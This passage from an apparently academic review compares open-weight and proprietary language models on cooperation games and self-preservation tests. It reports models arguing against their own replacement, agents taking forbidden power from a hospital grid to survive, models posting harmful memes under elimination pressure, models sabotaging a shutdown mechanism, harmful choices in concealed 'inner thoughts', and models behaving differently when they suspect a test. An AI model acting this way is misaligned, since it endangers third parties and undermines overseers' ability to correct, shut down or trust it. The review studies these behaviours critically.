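Kumar and colleagues found no effect from chain-of-thought prompting either, whereas Li and Shirado found a large drop in GPT-4o. However, Kumar and colleagues' standard prompt also told models to return only the decision in a fixed format. A non-thinking model that followed this instruction may have had nowhere to write its reasoning.

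### How much could an uneven mix explain?

The gap that an uneven mix creates between open-weight and proprietary models is

gap from the mix = difference in the share of reasoning models × effect of reasoning

Suppose reasoning models make up 60% of one group and 20% of the other. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, reasoning lowered cooperation by an average of 53 points over the five pairs, so this difference in mix alone would create a gap of 0.4 × 53, or about 21 points. With the 2-point effect that Kumar and colleagues estimate, the same difference in mix would create a gap of less than 1 point.

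The same formula gives the reasoning effect needed to produce the whole gap in an actual comparison. The MoralSim row assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without extended thinking, and the last row counts o3-mini's three settings as separate models.

| Comparison | Reasoning, open-weight | Reasoning, proprietary | Observed gap | Effect needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralSim | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | Open-weight 32 points less cooperative | Over 300 points |
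| SEBench, 2025 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | Open-weight 19 points less selfish | 32 points |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | 0 of 2 | 5 of 7 | Open-weight contributed 28 points more of the endowment | 40 points |

Different shares of reasoning models can't explain the gap between open-weight and proprietary models on MoralSim, because reasoning would have to change scores by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Open-weight models scored 31 points lower than proprietary ones among non-reasoning models and 27 points lower among reasoning models. To explain the gap on SEBench, reasoning would have to raise the rate of selfish choices by 32 points, but in the 2025 version, DeepSeek's reasoning model chose selfishly 2 points less often than its non-reasoning relative.

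In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the mix of reasoning and non-reasoning models matters much more. The proprietary reasoning models contributed 24 points less of their endowment than the two proprietary models without reasoning. Since five of the seven proprietary models were reasoning models, this difference accounts for 17 (24 × 5/7) of the 28 points by which the open-weight models seem more generous. Among the non-reasoning models alone, the open-weight models lead by 11 points. This lead comes from Llama, since DeepSeek-V3 contributed about as much as the two GPT-4o models.

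## Experiments that change the payoff and watch the response

Two models with the same cooperation rate may choose in different ways. Suppose one model helps its partner whenever helping also raises its own payoff, and another helps half the time regardless of its payoff. If helping raises the model's own payoff in half of a test's situations, both score 50%. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the private gain from helping and keep everything else the same. The first model will stop helping when doing so no longer raises its payoff, while the second will still help half the time.

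A model that gives some weight to its partner should also switch, but later. If it treats a point for the partner as worth w points of its own, it helps as long as

change in own payoff + w × change in partner's payoff > 0

A purely self-interested player has w = 0. A model that never switches may be following a habit, or its w may be so high that no payoff in the test changes its choice.

SEBench's incentive-removal test and the varied stakes in the ultimatum game also changed the payoff, but neither included an exact prediction of where a self-interested model should switch. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game that includes such a prediction.

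### Paying to warn a partner

In this game, each of two players has to choose one of four options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and only the other player can find out which. For example, if the first player's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the 13 is unsafe, the correct choice is the 8. The second player can spend its turn answering a simple question for 0.35 points. Or it can give up those points, look up the first player's unsafe option for a fee, and post a warning. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard in teams, in which one member bears the burden of an effort that others can't easily observe, and the others get most of the benefit.

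To isolate the private incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always looks up the model's unsafe option and uses any warning correctly. If both players choose correctly, they earn a team reward of 1 point, of which the model receives a share s and the partner the rest. With a fee of k, the model's payoffs are

looking up = 0.15 + s − k

answering the question = 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50

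The 0.15 is a reward for the model's own correct choice, which the script guarantees. The two payoffs are equal when the share s equals 0.35 plus the fee k, so with a fee of 0.10 a self-interested model should switch to looking up at a share of 0.45. At a share of 0.40, looking up earns 0.45 and answering the question earns 0.50. At a share of 0.50, looking up earns 0.55 and answering still earns 0.50.

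Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of fee and share. The table shows how often each model looked up the partner's unsafe option.

| Model | Developer | Weights | All cases where looking up lowered its payoff | Just below the switching point | At the switching point | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Proprietary | 0% | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Open | 0% | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
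| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Proprietary | 46% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | Proprietary | 70% | 67% | 79% | 99% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | 98% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron did almost exactly what self-interest predicts. For each of nine fees, Malenfant estimated a model's switching point as the share at which its look-up rate crossed 50%. The estimates differed from the predictions by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. Muse and Fable looked up more than half the time at every combination of fee and share, so they had no switching point to estimate. Muse still responded to the payoff, as its rate rose by 32 points from just below the predicted point to just above it, while Fable's rate barely changed.

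The small error for Opus is misleading because Opus looked up about 67% of the time when its share was zero, but only 15% just below the switching point and 100% at it. A reward that was slightly too small made it less helpful than no reward. In its written reasons, Opus mostly compared the two payoffs when they were close, and more often put the partner's safety first when its own loss was larger.

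Misunderstanding the payoffs can't explain these differences, because all five models identified the better-paying action at least 99.7% of the time. Fable usually acknowledged the loss and accepted it, writing in one case that "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". However, the prompt told the models to maximise their private payoff, so the test also measures obedience. Sol and Nemotron may have been following that instruction, while Fable may have been disregarding it. The word "unsafe" may also have prompted some models to apply their safety training. Repeating the test with an option described as unprofitable instead of unsafe would help to check this.

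Fable's nearly flat response could also come from a high weight on its partner's payoff, w, rather than from habit. Looking up raised the partner's payoff by 1.15 − s, where s is the share. The model's largest loss was 0.75 points, with no share and a fee of 0.40, and in that case the partner gained 1.15. Any model with a w above 0.75 / 1.15, or about 0.65, would look up in every case tested.

Such a high w is harder to reconcile with Fable's behaviour in the full game, where no script guaranteed the partner's help. Fable looked up 56% of the time when doing so was free, 6% at a fee of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Sol's exact self-interest did not carry over to the full game either. With equal shares, a self-interested player should stop looking up once the fee passes 0.15, even if it trusts its partner to continue. The pair does better, however, if both continue until 0.30. Sol still looked up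 about 80% of the time at fees of 0.20 and 0.25, and stopped almost completely only at 0.40.

Muse's look-up rate in the full game also fell steeply, from 77% to 3%, but most of the drop may not reflect the model's choices. Malenfant counts an unreadable answer as a decision not to look up, and the share of Muse's answers in a valid format fell from 72% to 3% over the same range of fees.

A low look-up rate can be harmless. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always has the highest visible value. When Malenfant used an automated method to improve Muse's prompt, the resulting prompts included an instruction to avoid that option. Muse then succeeded in every game while almost never looking anything up. Its success rate fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option was placed without regard to value, and to zero when the unsafe option always had the lowest value.

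The results do not split between open-weight and proprietary models. Nemotron, the only open-weight model in the private-share test, behaved much like Sol, while the other three proprietary models differed from Sol and from each other. Thirteen smaller open-weight models played only the full game, with look-up rates from 0.1% to 78%. Unreadable answers also affected some of these rates. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest, but only 14% of its answers were valid.

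### Contributing when there is nothing to protect

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, changed the danger that a group faces. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their savings with probability p. A player who pays the fair share of 20 in a successful group keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep

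(1 − p) × 40

The two outcomes are equally good when p is 50%. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is lower and exactly 120 in total when p is higher. When p is zero, contributing lowers a player's own payoff and helps nobody.

The table gives the average contribution per player. The last three columns come from a version with neutral wording, in which the prompt also stated that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

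| Model | Weights | Standard prompt, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Proprietary | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Proprietary | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | Proprietary | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

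With the standard prompt, every model except Grok contributed close to the fair share at every risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to remove even a small risk, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk, as four of the five models did. Luna was the exception, though with the standard prompt its contribution depended only on whether there was any risk.

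The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account" and included two hints at an equal split. Removing the hints did not lower any model's contributions, and neutral wording alone did not eliminate most of the zero-risk contributions. Stating the selfish goal nearly eliminated zero-risk contributions for Haiku and Gemini and greatly reduced them for Qwen. Even then, only Luna changed from contributing little at low risk to contributing the fair share at high risk.

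Several models identified which strategy earned more but did not use it. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying the fair share and reaching the target would earn more than contributing nothing and missing it. Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

The models did respond to other players. When Huynh and colleagues placed each model among five scripted partners who contributed fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best-paying response, risk would have explained half. The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all of those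 the optimal play was the fair share.

Any contribution made after the pool was full was wasted, whatever the model believed about its partners. Five partners who always contribute 4 units fill the pool by themselves in six rounds. Once the pool was full, Haiku, Gemini and Luna contributed about 1 unit or less, but Qwen contributed 8 and Grok 16. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this.

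Qwen's results also show how a habit can look selfish. It usually paid 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed its contribution. When its five partners each paid the fair share, the pool ended at 118 in almost every game. At a risk of 90%, skipping the last payment saves 2 units but lowers the player's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. A test based only on the last round would count this as self-interest, although a self-interested player would have paid.

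Qwen is the only open-weight model of the five. Unlike three of the proprietary models, it kept paying into a full pool, but Grok, the fourth proprietary model, wasted more than Qwen did.

### Generous choices, selfish play

Researchers can also vary the payoffs many times to estimate how much a model seems to value its partner's earnings. Abels and colleagues did this for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They first gave the models 15 kinds of one-off choice, such as dividing money with another person or giving up money for an environmental benefit. The models then played three two-player games: a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a game about using a shared resource. Each game had 500 scenarios with different returns, starting wealth and partners. The partner followed a script disclosed in the prompt, so the model did not have to guess the partner's behaviour.

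Abels and colleagues assume that a model values an outcome roughly as follows:

value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental benefit

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, inequality and the environment. The altruism weight a is 0 for a player who cares only about their own money and 0.5 for one who cares equally about both players' money. Suppose contributing a token costs a player 0.4 tokens overall and earns the partner 0.8. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, a player contributes if a is above 1/3. A player with a = 0 therefore keeps the token, while one with a = 0.5 contributes it, because 0.5 × 0.8 is more than 0.5 × 0.4.

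Models don't always choose their highest-value option, so the method also estimates how consistently they do. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means more consistent choices. Other terms account for short-sighted planning, repetition and random errors.

In the one-off choices, all three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own, but in every game the estimated altruism weight was close to zero. Abels and colleagues used the one-off choices to predict each model's final-round moves. In all three games, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. Poor planning can't explain the difference, since no later rounds remained.

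The public goods game is the clearest case of self-interested choices. Muse and Qwen earned a lot and left their partners with little, and Gemma did the same to a lesser extent. In the other two games, a high payoff need not come at the partner's expense, because a player who contributes enough to prevent a shared loss, or who avoids overusing a shared resource, protects both players' earnings.

Huynh and colleagues found a different mismatch. Their models could identify the selfish strategy but kept contributing, whereas these models made generous one-off choices and then played selfishly. This may be because a game with stated returns looks more like a textbook exercise than a question about dividing money does. The dictator game is also a one-off division of money, so a model that splits the money equally there may still play selfishly in a longer game.

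Instructions reduced the mismatch. The models' average altruism weight in the games was 0.05 when the prompt told them to value only their own money and 0.93 when it told them to value only their partner's. The selfish play therefore seems to be a default that a user can change. Estimates from one game predicted behaviour in another about as well as the instructions did, and sometimes better.

Abels and colleagues ran all three models on their own machines from available weights, so the study has no proprietary group. It shows that open-weight models can respond to payoffs in a fairly self-interested way, unlike Qwen3-235B in the collective-risk game. The two preceding studies tested other models from the same families as Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, and they used different games, so these results do not show a change within either family.

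### A game in which defecting never pays

Changing the payoffs so that cooperation is always better gives a simple check on whether a low cooperation rate reflects self-interest. De Melo and colleagues did this in their study of how reputation, an opponent's strategy and facial expressions affect cooperation. Alongside the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a second game, called the harmony game, with these payoffs:

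| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 8 each | 7 each |
| **Model defects** | 7 each | 3 each |

A self-interested player should always cooperate here, whatever it thinks of its partner. The older proprietary models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time on average, often because they copied the partner's defections. The newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in every round. When de Melo and colleagues set the newer models' thinking effort to the minimum, the models defected only once, so they did not need a long chain of reasoning to cooperate.

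None of the six open-weight models tested (Gemma 4, GLM-4.6V-Flash, InternVL3.5-GPT-OSS, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) cooperated fully in the harmony game. Defecting in that game lowers a model's own payoff, so it is a failure to follow the incentive, not a sign of selfishness. The same failure could lower a model's cooperation rate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where a benchmark would count it as self-interest.

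In the prisoner's dilemma, the open-weight models differed greatly in what they responded to. InternVL and Kimi consistently cooperated more with a generous opponent than with an exploitative one. Llama 4 barely distinguished between the two and sometimes cooperated more with the exploitative one, much as Llama 3.3 70B did in the 25-model tournament. Gemma and Qwen cooperated very little with an opponent with a bad reputation, even when it played generously.

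Each open-weight model played only five runs in each of the 18 conditions, compared with 39 for the older proprietary models and 10 for the newer ones. For a yes-or-no result, such as whether a model cooperates in the last round, a true rate of 50% gives a standard error of 22 percentage points with five runs, 16 with 10 and 8 with 39. Even five identical results are weak evidence, because a model that cooperates 55% of the time will cooperate in all five runs about once in every 20 sets. The 20 rounds within a run don't make up for the small number of runs, since each move depends on earlier ones.

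When the other conditions are combined, each model has 45 runs against generous opponents and 45 against exploitative ones, enough to detect a large response to the opponent's strategy. The data are much less reliable for patterns that depend on a particular combination of reputation, strategy and facial expression.

In the harmony game, only the newest proprietary models cooperated fully. The older proprietary models did not, and neither did the open-weight models. Size could also explain the difference. The open-weight models have between 9 and 35 billion parameters by de Melo and colleagues' count, and the game also required models to interpret pictures of faces, which smaller models may do less well. Testing a much larger open-weight model on the harmony game without the faces would help separate these explanations.

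## Self-preservation and survival pressure

In a test of self-preservation, the selfish choice keeps the player in operation, rather than gaining it points as defecting in a prisoner's dilemma does. Some theorists expect capable AI systems to resist shutdown whatever their goals, because a system that is off can't pursue any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. A system could resist for this reason without fearing death, as long as shutdown would interrupt its task.

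Some of these tests include questions about the model's own replacement. In others, such as MoralSim's survival condition, the only threat is to a simulated agent that the model controls.

### Judging the same upgrade from both sides

A model that advises a company to keep using it may have good reasons, since replacing software costs money and can cause faults. To separate such reasons from self-preservation, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the model each decision twice. In one version, the model is the system in use and a candidate with better average test scores may replace it, while in the other, the model is the candidate. The model should give the same advice both times because the scores don't change.

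The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it is that system, and replacing it when it is the candidate. A consistent model scores 0%, and one that answers at random scores 25% (0.5 × 0.5). In one example, the candidate led on all four tests, by 1.7 points on average. The model in service included this lead in its reasoning, then gave integration and running costs as reasons to keep the old system, although neither was in the prompt.

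| Family | Weights | Models | Lowest to highest rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Open | 1 | – | 76.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 | Open | 1 | – | 56.6% |
| GPT-OSS | Open | 2 | 51.5–54.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 | Open | 3 | 33.2–76.6% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3 | Open | 2 | 28.5–66.2% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 3 | 39.9–49.4% | 44.5% |
| Phi-4 | Open | 1 | – | 27.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Proprietary | 1 | – | 77.7% |
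| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 5 | 20.3–61.3% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Proprietary | 2 | 26.7–42.1% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | Proprietary | 2 | 3.5–13.8% | 8.7% |
| **All open-weight** | | 13 | 27.5–76.9% | 49.8% |
| **All proprietary** | | 10 | 3.5–77.7% | 35.2% |

The open-weight models' rates average 15 points higher than the proprietary models', but rates vary by 49 points within the open-weight group and 74 within the proprietary group. Without the two Claude models, the difference between the group averages shrinks to 8 points.

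Reasoning lowered self-preservation rates, whereas it increased self-interested choices in Li and Shirado's money games. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 86% to 42% when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 70% at low reasoning effort to 38% at high. A group with more non-reasoning models would therefore tend to look more self-preserving.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate, but it isn't especially consistent. In a breakdown of six models, it recommended the other system in both roles in 24% of scenarios, compared with 1% or less for the other five. When Migliarini and colleagues gave the models their real names and published test scores, it agreed to be replaced in at least half of trials with nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. They conclude that its low rate may reflect misplaced deference.

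### Taking power from hospitals

*Survival at Any Cost* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) introduces DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power a turn and shuts down permanently when it runs out. It can save its power, draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, or give power to another agent. It can also take 10 units from a city grid, which the prompt forbids because the grid supplies hospitals and homes.

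Each of the four agents needs 12.5 units of power to survive. When power is scarce, each starts with 10 and the battery holds 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. When power is plentiful, each starts with 30 and needs no more. The table shows how often the four agents together took power from the grid, averaged over ten simulations.

| Model | Weights | Grid use, scarce | Grid use, plentiful | Agents surviving, scarce |
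|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | 36.0 | 24.7 | 100% |
| o4-mini | Proprietary | 34.2 | 26.6 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Proprietary | 8.4 | 7.9 | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | Proprietary | 0.9 | 0.0 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Proprietary | 0.1 | 0.3 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 31.3 | 19.7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Open | 21.0 | 18.0 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 13.8 | 12.2 | 93% |
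| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 5.4 | 5.1 | 68% |
| Mistral Nemo | Open | 4.5 | 4.8 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 2.6 | 3.9 | 50% |
| **Mean, proprietary** | | 15.9 | 11.9 | 76% |
| **Mean, open-weight** | | 13.1 | 10.6 | 80% |

When power is scarce, the open-weight and proprietary groups differ by about 3 uses, while models within each group differ by 29 or more. Google's two Gemini models are at opposite ends of the proprietary group.

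Mohammadi and Yavari describe three overlapping types of model. They call Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B "ethical" because these models almost never used the grid, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen2.5-72B "exploitative". "Context-dependent" models, such as the DeepSeek model, used the grid more under scarcity, but so did all three exploitative models. Because the ethical models avoided the grid, fewer than half of their agents survived, although equal shares of the battery would have saved them all. Agents of every type rarely gave power away.

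Mohammadi and Yavari added simulated emotions to the two worst Gemini and Qwen models to reduce grid use. After an agent used the grid, they added text to its next prompts describing it as feeling guilty and wanting to make amends. After it shared power or met other agents, the added text described it as feeling satisfied and connected to the group. They also call this second mechanism trust.

| Condition, scarce power | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
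|---|---|---|
| No simulated emotions | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Trust only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Both | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Both, with a record of past guilt | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Standing instruction about both feelings | 8.5 | 20.8 |

Guilt accounted for most of the effect. The two mechanisms together cut Gemini's grid use by more than three-quarters. Mohammadi and Yavari argue that feedback after the act works much better than a standing instruction, but this holds only for Qwen. For Gemini, the two worked about equally well under scarcity, and the instruction worked better when power was plentiful. Since the "emotions" are sentences in the prompt, the experiment mainly shows how strongly wording can change these models' choices.

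### Posting harmful memes to stay in the market

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), a model plays an investor who picks a meme about a news event and a community to post it in, and earns "karma" from the votes. Some of the memes are harmful, such as those that contain slurs or call for violence. Under low pressure, the model simply builds up karma. In the "desperation" condition, it has to reach 50,000 karma or leave the simulation, and the prompt also describes a history of losses as the model's fault.

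The last two columns show how often the agent mentioned a harm or risk in its assessment before choosing a harmful meme.

| Model | Weights | Harmful choices, low pressure | Harmful choices, desperation | Harm acknowledged, low pressure | Harm acknowledged, desperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | 39% | 61% | 100% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 30% | 44% | 58% | 42% |
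| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 26% | 45% | 100% | 46% |
| Mistral Large | Unclear | 38% | 55% | 55% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 79% | 90% | 27% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 72% | 85% | 29% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 46% | 57% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 38% | 45% | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 31% | 58% | 100% | 90% |
| Mistral Small | Open | 31% | 38% | 78% | 36% |
| **Mean, proprietary** | | 32% | 50% | 86% | 44% |
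| **Mean, open-weight** | | 49% | 62% | 69% | 52% |

Sakib and colleagues call Mistral Large open-weight in one place and proprietary in another, so the group averages exclude it. Adding it to either group would change that group's rate of harmful choices by less than 2 points.

The open-weight models chose harmful memes more often than the proprietary models, by 18 points under low pressure and 12 under desperation. The open-weight models differed much more among themselves, with spreads of 48 and 52 points, respectively. The three proprietary models had spreads of 13 and 16 points, so the gap between the groups is larger than the proprietary spread only under low pressure. Gemma accounts for most of the gap. Without its two models, the gap is 5 points under low pressure and disappears under desperation. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the developer alone can't explain the difference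 either.

All ten models chose harmful memes more often under desperation, by an average of 15 percentage points, and acknowledgement fell in nine of them. However, the samples seem to be small. GPT-5.1's rates of harmful choices can't come from the 98 events that Sakib and colleagues report, but they match 9 in 23 rounds without desperation and 14 in 23 with it. Its acknowledgement rate, which fell from 100% to 43%, would then have gone from 9 out of 9 to 6 out of 14.

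A further experiment separated the desire for karma from the threat of removal. For the three models tested, the threat mattered more. An instruction to maximise karma aggressively changed harmful choices by −2 points (95% interval −12 to 8), while a calmly worded elimination rule raised them by 9 points (1 to 17).

The harmful choices were nevertheless a poor way to survive. If b is a meme's base value, a post in the right community earns 6b. Moderators remove 30% of harmful posts, each at a cost of 4b, so the expected return on a harmful meme is

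0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

A harmless meme of the same value returns 6b. The prompt included a warning about removals but not these values, so the agents may have believed that shocking content returned more.

Sakib and colleagues also removed the agent's own stake by having the same three models advise a client. Harmful choices rose by 9 points on average, though they should have become rarer if self-preservation caused them. Acknowledgement of harm rose by 13 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.1's rate barely changed. A personal stake may make a model less open about harm, but these models also made harmful choices without one.

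### Unclear instructions, role-play and suspected tests

An agent that resists shutdown may simply have received conflicting instructions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in more than 100,000 trials across 13 models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. It also reports that the models' behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. The DECIDE-SIM prompt creates a similar conflict by making survival the agent's "primary goal" while forbidding use of the grid. But that conflict can't explain the grid use when power was plentiful, because the agents could then survive without it.

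Migliarini and colleagues tested clearer instructions on Qwen3-30B. Telling the non-reasoning version to put the company's interests first lowered its self-preservation rate from 77% to 48%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32%. They interpret the remaining 32% as a robust tendency that competes with instructions, but unreliable instruction-following could also explain it. Telling the reasoning version to accept replacement lowered its rate to 3%.

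Role-play is harder to rule out. A model may argue for whichever system it is told to play. As a control, Migliarini and colleagues had models judge the two systems as an outsider. The non-reasoning Qwen3-30B agreed with its own outside verdict in about 86% of scenarios when it played the candidate replacement, but in only 32% when it played the system in service. Its advice was therefore distorted mainly when it played the system facing replacement, but a model acting out a reluctant employee would produce the same pattern.

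*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 scenarios with a safe choice that might lead to shutdown and a harmful one that protected the AI. Each model had to write a "superficial thought" for users and a concealed "inner thought". GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 1% of its superficial thoughts and 93% of its inner ones. Lu and colleagues treat the inner thought as a guide to what the model would do, but the model may be playing the two-faced AI that the prompt suggests. The rate of harmful choices in inner thoughts averages 46% for the seven proprietary models and 37% for the 13 open-weight ones, and ranges from about 0% to about 90% in both groups.

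Models may also treat a conversation as a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), models classified 15% to 55% of conversations as evaluations even when the prompt described the models as deployed. A model whose goal is to look safe would behave better in conversations it classifies as tests. Baek and colleagues propose that some models may instead misbehave, because they have learned that researchers find misbehaviour interesting.

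Migliarini and colleagues tested whether models were showing self-preservation as a performance for researchers by altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test. In a 49-billion-parameter Llama model, suppressing this activity left the self-preservation rate at about 56%, and strengthening it lowered the rate to 40%. This is evidence against a performance, at least in this model. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, both changes lowered the rate, but the results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. They could not run the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is proprietary. Haiku mentioned a conflict of interest or similar concern in 43% of its outputs, so its low self-preservation rate could reflect either fair judgement or caution under observation.

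*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that covers two other self-preservation studies, rates the tendency "weakly plausible". According to the review, the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler reactions to how a scenario is built. Models also don't always put survival first. In the simulated fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026), agents sometimes sacrificed themselves as well as their peers, and how readily they did so depended on scarcity and on one sentence of framing.

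### Selfish about money, selfish about survival?

Seven models took part in both the 25-model tournament and the replacement test. If models that are selfish about points are also selfish about survival, the less cooperative models should have higher self-preservation rates.

| Model | Cooperation in the tournament | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 13.8% |
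| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 28.5% |

The correlation is −0.63, which fits that expectation, but without Claude, the correlation among the other five models is +0.22. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, yet its self-preservation rate is close to what random answers would produce.

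DECIDE-SIM tested agents both when power was scarce and when it was plentiful enough that they did not need the grid. With plentiful power, average grid use was still 78% of its level under scarcity. The models that used the grid most under scarcity also used it most when power was plentiful (the correlation across the 11 models is 0.98), so survival pressure explains little of the difference between them. Some of the unnecessary use may be due to poor arithmetic. For example, one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent called 16 units "dangerously low" with nine turns left.

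Qwen2.5-72B looks selfish on both kinds of test. It had the highest SEBench score of the open-weight models and used the grid heavily. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave away more than half the money in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator game, but it cooperated in only 8% of tournament rounds and used the grid more than any other model under scarcity.

Even on two survival tests, the same model can get very different results. GPT-OSS-20B had a self-preservation rate of 55% on one, but it chose the harmful option in only 2% of Lu and colleagues' scenarios, partly because it refused to answer more than half of them. Claude models were the most consistent, with low rates in all three survival tests that included them. But in MoralSim's privacy dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost entirely stopped protecting users when its company could go bankrupt.

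## What a comparison of open-weight and proprietary models can establish

Thirteen comparisons score selfish behaviour in at least one open-weight and one proprietary model. The open-weight models were more selfish on average in seven of them, and the proprietary models in six. Gaps and ranges in the table are in percentage points, except for DECIDE-SIM, where they are numbers of uses of the forbidden power grid. A range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group.

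| Test | Models, open / proprietary | More selfish group and gap | Range, open | Range, proprietary | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBench, 2026 | 7 / 2 | Proprietary, 21 | 38 | 8 | Both proprietary models are "Flash" reasoning models |
| MoralSim | 4 / 5 | Open, 32 | 41 | 46 | Developer's country |
| GT-HarmBench, prisoner's dilemmas | 5 / 10 | Open, 8 | 76 or more | 96 | Size |
| 25-model tournament, cross-play | 5 / 11 | Proprietary, 7 | 30 | 55 | Unequal opponents |
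| Ultimatum game (Araujo and Uhlig) | 5 / 1 | Proprietary, 39 | 45 | – | Size and compression |
| Dictator game (Polachek and colleagues) | 1 / 9 | Open, 28 | – | 46 | A single open-weight model |
| Public goods, no reasoning (Li and Shirado) | 2 / 3 | Open, 55 | 41 | 4 | Developer |
| Public goods with punishment (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 2 / 7 | Proprietary, 28 | 22 | 48 | Reasoning |
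| Costly warnings (Malenfant) | 1 / 4 | Open, 54 | – | 98 | A single open-weight model |
| Replacement test (Migliarini and colleagues) | 13 / 10 | Open, 15 | 49 | 74 | Reasoning |
| DECIDE-SIM, scarce power | 6 / 5 | Proprietary, 3 uses | 29 uses | 36 uses | Size |
| MemeEconomy, low pressure | 6 / 3 | Open, 18 | 48 | 13 | Size |
| *Survive at All Costs*, inner thoughts | 13 / 7 | Proprietary, 9 | About 90 | About 90 | Refusals |

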